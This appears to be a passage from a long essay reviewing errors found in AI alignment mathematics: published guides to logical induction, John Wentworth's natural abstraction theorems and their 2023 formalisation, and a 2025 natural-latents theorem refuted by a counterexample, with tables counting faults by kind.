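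The same guide omits a restriction on the operations traders may use. It allows the reciprocal of any formula, whereas the paper allows only 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. With ordinary reciprocals, a trader could buy 1/(0.5 − p) shares at price p. It would buy 2 shares at $0 and sell 2 at $1, but no price in between would bring its trade to zero. The guide mentions that formulas must be continuous, so an attentive reader could restore the restriction.

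The guide's summary of the theorem about sequences is wrong in two ways. It requires an efficient way to prove the sentences, although an efficient way to list them is enough. It also states that the probabilities converge "within finite time", although the theorem only shows that they converge in the limit. Garrabrant apparently commented that the guide was mostly accurate.

In the paper, the program that writes a trader's strategies receives only the day number, and the formula it writes looks up past prices. The first guide suggests that the program itself can see those prices, and a reader of this guide wasn't sure whether it could.

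The third guide, a detailed companion to the paper, states that proved and disproved sentences "will obviously get a probability of 1 or 0". This is true only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days, so it could price every theorem at zero on day 1,000.

### Gains that later disappear

By April 2018, Appel had argued in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that prices which never change always fail the criterion. This consequence of the definition of exploitation surprised several readers. The limit of a logical inductor is a fixed set of prices, so a trader could exploit a reasoner that skipped to its own final, perfected beliefs.

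Appel's argument used sentences that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can neither prove nor disprove. C₁ states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, C₂ states that it remains consistent with C₁ added, and so on. A string such as 010 stands for "C₁ is false, C₂ is true and C₃ is false". Each day a trader sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next string. Since prices never change, it gets its money back each time and never has more than $1 at risk. There are 2ᵐ strings of length m and their prices add up to $1, so at least one costs at most 1/2ᵐ dollars. For m = 10, $1 buys at least 1,024 shares of that string.

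A commenter pointed out that many of these strings are impossible, because C₂ implies C₁. Of the eight strings of length 3, only 111, 110, 100 and 000 can occur, and the cheap string may be one of the others. The commenter suggested instead using sentences that make every string possible.

The result in the title holds without this repair. There are m + 1 possible strings of length m, so a share in the cheapest costs at most 1/(m + 1) dollars. For m = 9, a dollar buys at least ten shares, and the trader is $9 ahead in some plausible world. The gain grows without limit as m increases, but it may appear in a different world each time. Appel had also claimed that the gains could all appear in one world, and that claim does need the new sentences.

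Appel suggested two ways to weaken the criterion. One would count a trader's gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the value of the trader's holdings to tend to infinity, since Appel's trader is $1 down most of the time and only occasionally far ahead. The commenter sketched an argument that constant prices fail the second version too. A trader looks for a sequence of sentences where the probability that the first n are all true is at most 1/2ⁿ, and for each n spends 1/2ⁿ dollars on shares in all n being true. It spends at most $1 in total and gets at least one share each time, so its holdings grow without limit if all the sentences are true.

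### One process or every process?

In the discussion under the first guide, one reader found Appel's result troubling for the whole criterion. Another replied that a weaker criterion would accept constant prices, and argued that the paper should have defined a logical inductor as one procedure that works for every deductive process. Under that requirement, the weaker criterion and the original accept the same procedures.

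For example, suppose A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are unrelated sentences, and the process announces on day n that Aₙ is false. A market that prices them all at zero from the start is right about everything. But on day n a trader can get n shares of Aₙ₊₁ for nothing. Those shares could plausibly be worth n dollars for one day, and then they are worthless. The trader never makes any money, yet it exploits the market according to the definition.

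This market would pass a weaker criterion that counts only worlds the process never rules out, because the market's designer knew what the process would output. If the process instead output that each Aₙ is true, a trader could buy one free share a day and be n dollars ahead after n days. A procedure that has to work for both processes can't rely on knowing the output in advance.

As the commenter complained, the paper defines a logical inductor relative to a single process. But on day n its algorithm uses only the sentences released so far, and it works whatever the process releases later. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved that the universal version of the definition can be met, although they didn't state it that way.

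The claim that the weaker and original criteria are equivalent is harder to assess. The commenter, who was recalling the proof from memory, credited most of it to Sam Eisenstat and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. A reader later asked whether the proof had appeared and was told "not yet".

### Traders with more time

The criterion doesn't depend on polynomial time in particular. The shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls that choice "not crucial to the definition".

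A short proof in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* supports this. It keeps only a logical inductor's prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. No trader that runs in exponential time can exploit the shortened market. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original inductor by making the same trades on those days, because time polynomial in the day number is eventually enough for a calculation exponential in n.

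However, averaging two logical inductors of different strengths can produce something that isn't a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample using sentences φₙ that state "the first inductor prices φₙ below 50¢ on day n". The first inductor's prices for these sentences settle near 50¢. The second can't be exploited even by traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices, so it prices the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near zero. The average is about 75¢ for a true sentence and 25¢ for a false one. A simple trader can buy the sentences priced near 75¢ and sell those priced near 25¢, gaining about 25¢ each time.

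Another discussion under the first guide was about what happens when traders have no time limit. The guide had contrasted Solomonoff's uncomputable method of induction with Garrabrant's computable one. A commenter called this misleading, since each method has computable and uncomputable versions, and Garrabrant's becomes uncomputable if traders have unlimited time. Someone else wondered whether prices would then jump to their final values in one step.

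Suppose an all-knowing trader is alone in the market and buys one share of a true sentence every day. The algorithm can still sell it the share for 50¢ on day 1, because that day's allowance is 50¢. The price has to approach $1 only as the allowance shrinks.

But the commenter was right that such a market can't be computable, at least when the process eventually settles every finite calculation. Let ψₙ state that the market prices ψₙ below 50¢ on day n. A trader with unlimited time can run the market's program, find the price, and learn whether ψₙ is true. It then buys one share if ψₙ is true or sells one if it's false, and gains at least 50¢ once the process settles ψₙ. If it waits for that before trading again, its gains grow without limit while its risk stays bounded. The continuity requirement doesn't rule out this trader, because its strategy for the day is a fixed order to buy or sell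 one share.

Garrabrant and colleagues require markets to be computable, so under their definitions every logical inductor over such a process can be exploited by some computable trader. Their proof also needs a time limit to list the traders, because otherwise the algorithm could wait forever for a program that never finishes. The proof gives each program a fixed number of steps and counts it as making no trade if it hasn't finished by then.

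### A second proof with gamblers

The closest thing to an independent re-derivation is an early paper on the ideas that became infra-Bayesianism. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considered a forecaster that sees an infinite sequence of observations and has a countable list of incomplete models, each essentially a credal set over such sequences. She proved that there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. For example, if each observation in an odd position repeats the one before it, the forecaster learns this pattern however complicated the other observations are.

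Kosoy's proof also uses a market, in which a countable set of gamblers bets against the forecaster. The forecasts keep the gamblers as a group from making a net profit, so each gambler's profit is bounded. For every incomplete model, some gamblers place bets that must pay if the model is true, so the forecasts have to approach the model. She took this method from logical induction and noted that similar ideas had appeared in a simpler setting as "defensive forecasting".

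The details differ enough to make this a check on the central argument. Her forecasts are whole probability distributions instead of prices for finitely many sentences, so she needed a more general fixed-point theorem than Brouwer's. She reached the same conclusion, that one forecaster can bound the profit of every gambler on a countable list.

Her theorem doesn't cover most of the 2016 paper. She proved that a forecaster exists without giving an algorithm for it, and set computational complexity aside. Coherence is automatic in her setting because every forecast is already a probability distribution. Her result about repeated observations resembles the theorem about sequences of theorems, but it has no deductive process and no proofs that take longer and longer to arrive. She also didn't cover a logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices. She wasn't an author of the 2016 paper, but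 she gave the same institutional address, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Counting the faults

The table leaves out misprints, Appel's proposals for a weaker criterion, and the complaints about naming and the choice of definition. "Later work" covers the three guides and Appel's post.

| Fault | The 2016 paper | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | 0 | 0 |
| Missing assumption | 0 | 1 |
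| Proof gap | 2 | 4 |
| Overstated reading | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear step | 1 | 1 |

The unclear step in the 2016 paper is the definition of exploitation, which counts gains that later disappear. Readers pointed this out, along with the impossible strings in Appel's post, and asked what information a trader's program can access. Apparently nobody had reported the other eight faults, including the $896 loss in the first guide, which becomes clear when someone adds up the trader's bills.

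## What did rewriting the natural abstraction proofs in 2023 reveal?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that small summaries can describe large physical systems well, and that many different minds will learn to use much the same summaries. For example, you can work out how fast a metal gear is turning from any patch of it, but you can learn almost nothing about a distant patch from the jiggling of one atom. Anyone who wants to predict what the gear will do will therefore track its rotation and ignore the atom. If the hypothesis is true, an AI's concepts should overlap with human ones. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discussed how the idea might help explain agency. He considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and wanted theorems that would make abstractions easy enough to compute that it could be tested.

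In March 2023, *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, divided the programme into nine claims, rewrote two of its theorems with formal proofs, and criticised the programme. Chan proved the Telephone theorem, Lang proved the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, and Jenner wrote most of the post. Wentworth met them and saw a draft. Both theorems had been public for about a year and a half, but nobody had fully formalised them. In another post, Wentworth had said he would ignore some subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

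### The Telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) applies the idea behind the game of telephone to physics. In the game, each player whispers a message to the next, and most of the content is soon lost. Similarly, a toaster's heat reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, each of which affects only the next.

Let X₀ be the original message and X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on the later ones. They form a Markov chain, which means that each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Let fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ) be the probabilities that someone who hears Xₜ should give to the possible original messages. The theorem has two parts:

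P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)) for every t,

fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability as t → ∞.

The first part, that these probabilities contain all the information Xₜ gives about X₀, is nearly true by definition. The second part is that the probabilities converge.

Suppose the message is the result of a fair coin flip and each player gets it wrong 10% of the time. After t steps, the message is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, which is 90% after one step, 76% after three and 55% after ten. The listener's probabilities approach 50%, so in the limit the message carries no information about the flip.

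Wentworth argued that information about X₀ can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so the loss at each step must eventually become tiny. His appendix then proved that if two neighbouring messages contain exactly the same information about X₀, then fₜ(Xₜ) and fₜ₊₁(Xₜ₊₁) are equal with probability 1. But in the coin example the information never stops shrinking, and as a reader commented under the post, the appendix had no proof for such cases. Lang's earlier note, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023), also covered only exact conservation, and he later marked it obsolete.

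The proof in the joint post handles the limit in four steps. Write I(A; B) for the information that A and B share.

1. Since I(X₀; Xₜ) decreases towards a limit, the loss between step t and any later step s is as small as we like once t is large enough.
2. Because the messages form a Markov chain, this loss equals I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₛ), the information about X₀ that someone who has heard Xₛ would still gain from Xₜ.
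3. When that amount is small, X₀ and Xₜ are almost independent given Xₛ, so fₜ(Xₜ) and fₛ(Xₛ) are probably close together.
4. Since this holds for every later step s, the sequence converges in probability.

The rewriting also made explicit that the variables must be discrete or have densities, and in what sense the sequence converges. However, the short version in the post omits a condition that Wentworth had mentioned in passing, that the shared information is finite at the start. The first step of the proof needs this condition because the loss can otherwise be undefined. For example, if X₀ is a random whole number with infinite entropy and every player repeats it perfectly, the loss at each step is infinity minus infinity.

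The theorem is still true in such cases because, for any event about X₀, its probabilities given X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on form a backward martingale, and backward martingales always converge.

### What the Telephone theorem leaves open

Jenner, Lang and Chan used the theorem as a case study in their appendix, comparing what it proves with how Wentworth had described it. They first objected to the notation, because stating the theorem in terms of fₙ without saying that fₙ is just a conditional distribution makes it easy to imagine a simple, interpretable quantity such as temperature.

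Wentworth had also written that the theorem implies distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. But the theorem doesn't limit the summary's size. If every player perfectly repeats a million random bits, the summary needs a million bits at any distance. Elsewhere he had called the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven", while adding that the theorems had not yet dealt with dimension.

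The word "deterministic" was also a problem. Wentworth described long-range information as carried by quantities that are equal from one layer to the next. The probability of exact equality can be zero at every step, though a reader could easily take the description to mean that it keeps increasing.

In Wentworth's own example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error each time. If each cut has a standard error of 1 mm, the average length in the tenth generation differs from the average in the ninth by about 0.03 mm. The averages are never exactly equal, yet each one estimates the original length to within a standard error of 1 mm, however many generations pass. The 2021 post has a section on this loophole, but a later project update by Wentworth left it out and described all information as "either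 perfectly conserved or completely lost" in the long run.

The most serious objection was that useful abstractions exist at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise destroys that information long before it could reach another galaxy. Likewise, the coin message is still right three times out of four after three steps, although none of its information remains in the limit.

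### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a hundred measurements needs to keep only the sample mean and variance. A summary that loses no information about the parameters is called a sufficient statistic. The classical Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem states that, for independent draws from one distribution, such a summary can stay the same size as data accumulate only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, such as the normal distributions. Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) extended the theorem to variables that influence one another or have different distributions, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others.

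Let X be all the variables together and Θ the unknown parameters. Suppose that the distribution is a product of factors, where Yᵢ stands for the few variables that appear in the ith factor:

P(X | Θ) = ψ₁(Y₁ | Θ) · ψ₂(Y₂ | Θ) · …

Suppose also that some summary G(X), consisting of D numbers, is sufficient, so that P(Θ | X) = P(Θ | G(X)). Then

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Yᵢ)) · h(X) · ∏ ψⱼ(Yⱼ | Θ),

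where U and each gᵢ consist of at most D numbers. The product at the end covers a small set of exceptions, and the sum covers all other factors. Apart from the exceptions, the data therefore affect what we learn about Θ only through D sums.

For example, suppose 99 instruments measure a quantity θ with normal errors of known size, and a hundredth has Cauchy errors, which are occasionally very large. The hundredth reading and the sum of the other 99 together form a sufficient summary, so D is 2 and the hundredth instrument is the only exception.

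The original statement omitted two assumptions, both of which came up in the comments:

- The set of possible data must not depend on the parameter. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest is a sufficient summary, but these distributions are not an exponential family. Wentworth replied, "Good catch, thanks." The classical theorem has this condition, as *KPD is a weak obstruction* explains, and the 2023 version ensures it by requiring every factor to be positive.
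- The summary must be smooth. Otherwise one number can encode many, for instance by alternating the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 to get 0.142536, and "dimension" means nothing. Wentworth had left this assumption in a companion post.

Wentworth's proof was already fairly detailed. It compares the probability of the data under θ with its probability under a fixed reference value, then takes logarithms, which turns the product of factors into a sum. Lang's version uses the same strategy but also covers Markov random fields, in which influences have no direction. Some of the regularity conditions still needed clarifying in 2023.

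A smaller mistake apparently went unnoticed. Wentworth considered networks in which each variable has at most k neighbours, counting its parents, its children and its children's other parents. He put the number of exceptions below k²D. This fails for the 100 instruments, which are independent given θ, because k is then 0 and there would have to be fewer than zero exceptions. The correct limit is (k² + 1)D, since each of up to D variables can add itself, k neighbours and k − 1 further children of each neighbour, for a total of 1 + k + k(k − 1) = k² + 1. The difference hardly matters in practice.

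Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should have the exponential form, and wrote that "a sparse causal model is all we need to apply the theorem". But the theorem also requires a small summary G, which may not exist even when Θ is small. If all 100 instruments had Cauchy errors, there would still be only one unknown quantity, but any smooth sufficient summary would need at least 100 numbers.

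Wentworth had also hoped to apply the theorem to information stored in many places at once, which he discussed in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). That post identifies redundant information by repeatedly redrawing each variable given the others and checking what information remains. Its first theorem was supposed to show that redrawing preserves the system's sparse structure. Wentworth told Jenner, Lang and Chan that the proof sketch was wrong and the theorem might be false. He thought there was an 80% chance that the exponential-family result he had hoped to derive was also false. Jenner, Lang and Chan had not found this mistake, and their post mentions it only briefly.

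### How Wentworth replied

Wentworth answered the main criticisms in a long comment.

| Criticism | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|
| The theorems ignore how a mind represents information | Agreed, and said he had spent the past month on this |
| The definitions depend on the choice of variables | Disagreed |
| The theorems concern infinite limits | Agreed |
| Theorems don't support several key claims | Mostly agreed, and conceded an overstatement |
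| The statements and proofs are imprecise | Partly agreed, but defended his approach |
| There are few experiments | Said he had run simple ones, mainly to guide his own thinking |

The criticism about representation is based on an example from cryptography. A one-way permutation scrambles a message so that nobody can feasibly unscramble it, even though the result still contains all the original information. Two AIs could therefore have the same information in forms that neither could translate, and their abstractions would still count as the same under the theorems.

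The dispute about variables remained unsettled. Suppose the positions of two particles are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each position then contains about 0.74 bits of information about the other. But we can also describe the same system with two independent variables, the average of the positions and the difference between them, and then the redundant information disappears.

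Wentworth thought physics ruled out most such redescriptions because influences travel locally, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix several distant patches of space. The response was that physicists often describe a large group of particles by their centre of mass, which mixes all of them. Many small local changes can also add up to a global one.

Wentworth wrote about the missing support that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. He had treated deterministic constraints as low-dimensional because of his intuitions from physics, but he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

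He defended the imprecise proofs by arguing that researchers should add formality only once they have found the right formalism. He already believed the theory would have to deal with finite approximations but didn't know how, so he sketched the proofs in only the detail he expected to carry over. He also thought academics spend too much effort making their work easy to defend. Jenner, Lang and Chan had argued that precise statements make mistakes easier to find, because one counterexample can refute a precise claim but not every version of a vague one.

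Later events partly support Wentworth. In May 2023, his *The Lightcone Theorem* proposed a new foundation to replace the Telephone theorem, so a polished proof of the older result would soon have become less useful. But this doesn't excuse the claim about low-dimensional summaries, which he could have avoided without knowing the right formalism.

In a retrospective, one of the critics regretted not making their core disagreements clearer. The two sides had seemed to agree on most points in the comments, but this critic still found Wentworth's writing far more optimistic than their own views.

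### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his own review twelve days after the joint post. He had questioned Wentworth at length the year before.

Soares's main target was another theorem about redundant information. For an infinite set of variables, let F be the information that survives when each variable is redrawn given the others. Given F, any other finite amount of information about the system should share almost nothing with variables far along an infinite list. Soares found a counterexample, a list that repeats one variable forever. Wentworth explained that the variables had to be distinct, which means the theorem needs infinitely many of them. Soares objected that "There are only finitely many windows!", because he had hoped to learn why people share concepts such as "window".

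In the comments, Soares extended this objection to the Telephone theorem. He wrote that the theorem applied only to the infinite case and that, in its current form, its conclusion was not the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. This seems slightly too harsh, because the 2023 proof implies a finite result. If a one-bit message passes through 100 steps, the losses total at most one bit, so at least one step loses no more than 0.01 bits. Across that step, the listener's probability for the message changes by less than 0.06 on average. But the result doesn't identify the step or show that the surviving information resembles any human concept.

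Soares also found the gap in the argument about exponential families. He told Wentworth that assuming a small summary G was close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth had been treating a small Θ as if it guaranteed a small G. He agreed this was "a great big gap" and admitted he had kept forgetting to distinguish the two.

Soares found another mistake by reducing a general claim to a small example. Wentworth had argued that markets model intelligence better than single agents do, partly because markets can turn down certain gains. Suppose Alice would lose $1 and Bob would gain $3 from one trade, and the reverse from another. Alice would veto the first trade and Bob the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two capable reasoners would accept both trades or agree in advance to share the gains. He had first made this objection in abstract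 terms, and Wentworth changed his mind only after Soares gave the example.

One commenter disagreed that Wentworth had oversold his work, having asked him about his progress every month or two and always heard that the mathematics was not yet robust. Wentworth replied that he had talked to Soares when his own confidence in how widely his results applied was at a peak, and that he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

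### Did the reviewers find the same faults independently?

Soares read the joint post before publishing his own and called it more thorough. But his conversations with Wentworth took place more than a year earlier, so he found the problem with infinite limits before he could have read about it in the joint post.

Jenner, Lang and Chan may not have found the problem independently of Soares. They talked to Wentworth after Soares had spent many hours pressing him on it, and Wentworth may have passed on what he had learned. A capture-recapture estimate of the number of errors based on the two reviews could therefore be too low.

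The rest of their criticisms overlapped only partly. Both reviews objected that Wentworth claimed more in prose than his theorems proved. Only Soares pointed out the confusion between Θ and G, and only the joint post raised the problems of representation and choice of variables. Soares had tried to connect the theorems to ordinary objects, while the others had listed the programme's claims and looked for a proof of each.

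### The faults by kind

The table covers Wentworth's theorems and what he concluded from them. It leaves out the argument about markets, disagreements about which definitions to use, and two arguments about redundant information that nobody had yet turned into full proofs. "Rewriting" here means the joint post.

| Fault | Wentworth's posts | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | 0 | 0 |
| Missing assumption | 2 | 0 |
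| Proof gap | 3 | 1 |
| Overstated reading | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear step | 2 | 0 |

The overstated readings concern low-dimensional summaries, exact constraints, finite distances and exponential families. The unclear steps are the use of fₙ, which isn't explained, and the endpoint of the redrawing process, because Wentworth didn't specify in what sense the process converges. One of the three proof gaps is in the theorem about redrawing, and that theorem may be false.

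Both formalised theorems survived. Commenters had already reported the two missing assumptions and the gap in the Telephone proof. The joint post's main contribution was comparing the theorems with the surrounding prose, which exposed three of the four overstated readings, while Soares found the fourth.

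## How was a 2025 theorem about natural latents refuted and replaced?

By 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell were working with definitions of natural latents that allow for small errors. In August they posted a theorem about how such errors behave. About eight weeks later, two readers refuted it with a counterexample, and the comments under the post record much of how they found it.

### Two kinds of natural latent

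The definitions measure errors by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the cost of predicting with Q when outcomes actually follow P. It is not symmetric. Suppose P is a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of one in a million. Then D(P‖Q) is about 6.2, because heads keeps coming up and Q had almost ruled it out. But D(Q‖P) is only about 0.69, because someone who expects a fair coin is never very surprised.

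Let X₁ and X₂ be two things an agent observes and Λ a hidden variable. Λ is a natural latent to within ε if it meets three conditions:

- Mediation: D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X₁|Λ] P[X₂|Λ]) ≤ ε. Given Λ, the two observables are almost independent.
- Redundancy from X₁: D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ|X₁]) ≤ ε. Someone who knows X₁ learns almost nothing more about Λ from X₂.
- Redundancy from X₂: the same with X₁ and X₂ exchanged.

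These conditions allow Λ to contain details that neither observable reveals, so Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent stochastic. A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter redundancy condition, that each observable almost determines Λ. In the comments under *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), Alfred Harwood, who later helped refute the theorem, gave the example of someone tossing a coin many times in two separate runs, with the coin's exact bias written on a label. The full label is a stochastic latent, since either run gives an equally good estimate of it. The label's first binary digit, which shows roughly whether the coin favours heads, is a deterministic latent because either run will usually reveal it.

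Wentworth and Lorell had offered the bounty in April 2025 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. The false theorem was a step towards that proof.

### The theorem and its proof

Resampling replaces Λ with a new variable Λ′. You look only at X₂, work out the probabilities it implies for Λ, and draw Λ′ from them. Λ′ then meets the redundancy condition from X₂ exactly, because nothing else went into choosing it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, stated that the other redundancy condition survives too. If Λ meets both conditions to within ε, and every combination of values has positive probability, then

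D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ′] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ′|X₁]) ≤ 9ε.

Their proof had three steps.

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p. A bound on the ratio of the errors therefore holds in general if it holds when all the errors are tiny.
2. When the errors are tiny, the KL divergence is approximately twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))².
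3. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, like ordinary distance. Three hops lead from X₂'s prediction of Λ to X₁'s prediction of Λ′, and each has an average length of at most √(ε/2). The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and squaring and doubling that gives 9ε.

They also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest new error they found was about four times the sum of the two old ones, which suggested that the true constant might be 8. They thought a better proof could bring it down to 4.

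### How Gillen and Harwood found the mistake

Jeremy Gillen, one of the first to comment, wrote that the first step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious, but that everything else made sense. He and Harwood were starting a project on natural latents at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had meant to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before they began. So they decided to work through that proof until they understood each step, and then improve its constant.

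A numerical test exposed the mistake. According to the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the people who found it had already gone through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They wanted numerical evidence that a smaller constant was possible before trying to prove it, but their program returned ratios that were too large. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. They accepted the result, a ratio above 10, only after redoing the calculation in SymPy, which can work to as many digits as needed. They then went back to the proof and found the step that failed.

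Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own searches and had also attributed them to numerical error. This was reasonable because the suspicious cases put nearly all the probability on a few outcomes, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so it can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ from 1. Even SymPy occasionally lost precision without warning, and Harwood and Gillen later switched to Mathematica.

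The search took about 20 hours, and understanding and verifying the flaw took several more days. They reported the flaw in mid-October 2025, about eight weeks after the theorem became public on 21 August.

### A counterexample with four outcomes

A simplified version of the counterexample fits in a small table, where n is a tiny probability:

| X₁ | X₂ | Λ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
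| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 − n |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | n |

The two observables nearly always agree. When both are 0, Λ is a fair coin flip, and when X₁ is 1, Λ is always 0. X₂ therefore adds no information about Λ once X₁ is known, so the redundancy error from X₁ is exactly zero. Someone who knows only that X₂ is 0 would expect Λ to be a fair coin flip, which is slightly wrong because of the last row, and the redundancy error from X₂ is about n ln 2.

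Now resample from X₂. In the last row X₂ is 0, so Λ′ is a fair coin flip and equals 1 half the time. But someone who knows only that X₁ is 1 thinks Λ′ is almost certainly 0, and gives Λ′ = 1 a probability of only about n. Each time it happens, the prediction pays a penalty that grows as n shrinks. The new error divided by the old one is approximately

(ln(1/n) − 0.39)/1.39,

which has no upper limit.

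| n | Error before | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.7 |

When n is one in a million, the ratio exceeds 9. Each further thousandfold reduction in n adds about 5 to the ratio, so the theorem would still be false with a larger constant in place of 9. The four combinations missing from the table have probability zero, which the theorem doesn't allow, but giving them tiny positive probabilities changes the ratio as little as you like.

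The version in the comments does this. Its code uses eight probabilities: 1/4 twice, a remainder close to 1/2, and five tiny ones called b, rb and c (three times). The comments give a formula for the limiting ratio as c tends to zero with b = 10c. The eight numbers produce that formula if rb and b are the probabilities of Λ = 0 and Λ = 1 when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0, and c fills the other gaps. The ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones then tends to

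(r + 1)b/(2(b + c)) = 5(r + 1)/11.

This also grows without limit as r increases. The ratio approaches the formula's value very slowly. For r = 20 million, the formula gives about 9 million, but the ratio is only about 137 at the values in the code, where b is 10⁻⁹⁰.

### Why the second step failed

Twice the squared Hellinger distance approximates the KL divergence well when P(x)/Q(x) is close to 1 for every outcome. The first step instead makes the errors small by shrinking P and Q together, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

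For example, let P give heads a probability of z and let Q give it z/100. For small z, the KL divergence is about 3.6z and twice the squared Hellinger distance is about 1.6z. Both tend to zero, but their ratio stays above 2 however small z is. If Q gives heads a millionth of P's probability, the ratio is about 6.4. Gillen was right to suspect the first step, because although its algebra is correct, it produces exactly the cases in which the second step is invalid.

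Gillen's first explanation of the flaw was slightly wrong, because it said that the third-order term of the approximation stays constant as z shrinks. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the whole expansion is multiplied by P(x), so the term does vanish, and they weren't yet sure that the flaw was fatal. The step still fails because the second-order term vanishes just as fast. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that it was invalid after looking at the code and redoing the calculation.

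The third step is sound by itself, so the theorem holds with the same constant if squared Hellinger distance replaces KL divergence throughout.

### Looking for a repair

Soon after the refutation, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory. They considered changing their error measure to count only predictions about the observables. A commenter asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial. It does, because summing P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ|X₂] over all values of Λ gives P[X₁, X₂], so the error is always zero. They agreed that this form of the measure would not work.

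Next they tried a conjecture about changing a distribution to satisfy one condition exactly, then another. They guessed that the total change would be at most a constant times the sum of the changes needed to satisfy each condition separately. Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to the most general version, which covered arbitrary patterns of dependence. But they proved the version for the two redundancy conditions after an evening's exchange with a language model.

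To state that lemma, let Q be the distribution in which Λ depends only on X₁, and S the one in which it depends only on X₂. Let R be the result of applying both conditions, first the one from X₂ and then the one from X₁. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof has two steps. First, D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R). Second, averaging two distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. Q and R come from averaging P and S over X₂ for each value of X₁, so D(Q‖R) ≤ D(P‖S).

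The false theorem was about D(S‖R), where outcomes follow the resampled distribution S instead of the original P. In the counterexample, the combination X₁ = 1 and Λ = 1 never occurs under P, so the tiny probability R gives it adds nothing to D(P‖R), which is about 0.5n and below the lemma's limit of 0.69n. The combination does occur under S, which makes D(S‖R) so large. The lemma is therefore true but doesn't restore the theorem.

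On 31 October 2025, Lorell posted a replacement that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(P‖Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The replacement theorem uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q each with their average. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no single outcome can add more than ln 2 to the divergence. The square root of the divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so Lorell could treat it as a distance in the proof and avoid the approximation that had failed.

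If the errors of Λ are ε₁ and ε₂ for redundancy from X₁ and X₂, and ε₃ for mediation, resampling from X₁ gives a latent with errors of at most

0, (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)².

When all three original errors are at most ε, both bounds are 9ε, with the same constant as in the false theorem. In the counterexample, with resampling from X₂, the ratio is about 1.8 for every small n. The replacement also covers mediation, which the original did not. But the rest of the theory still used KL divergence, and Lorell wanted a better reason to switch than the fact that the proof worked.

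### The larger theorem

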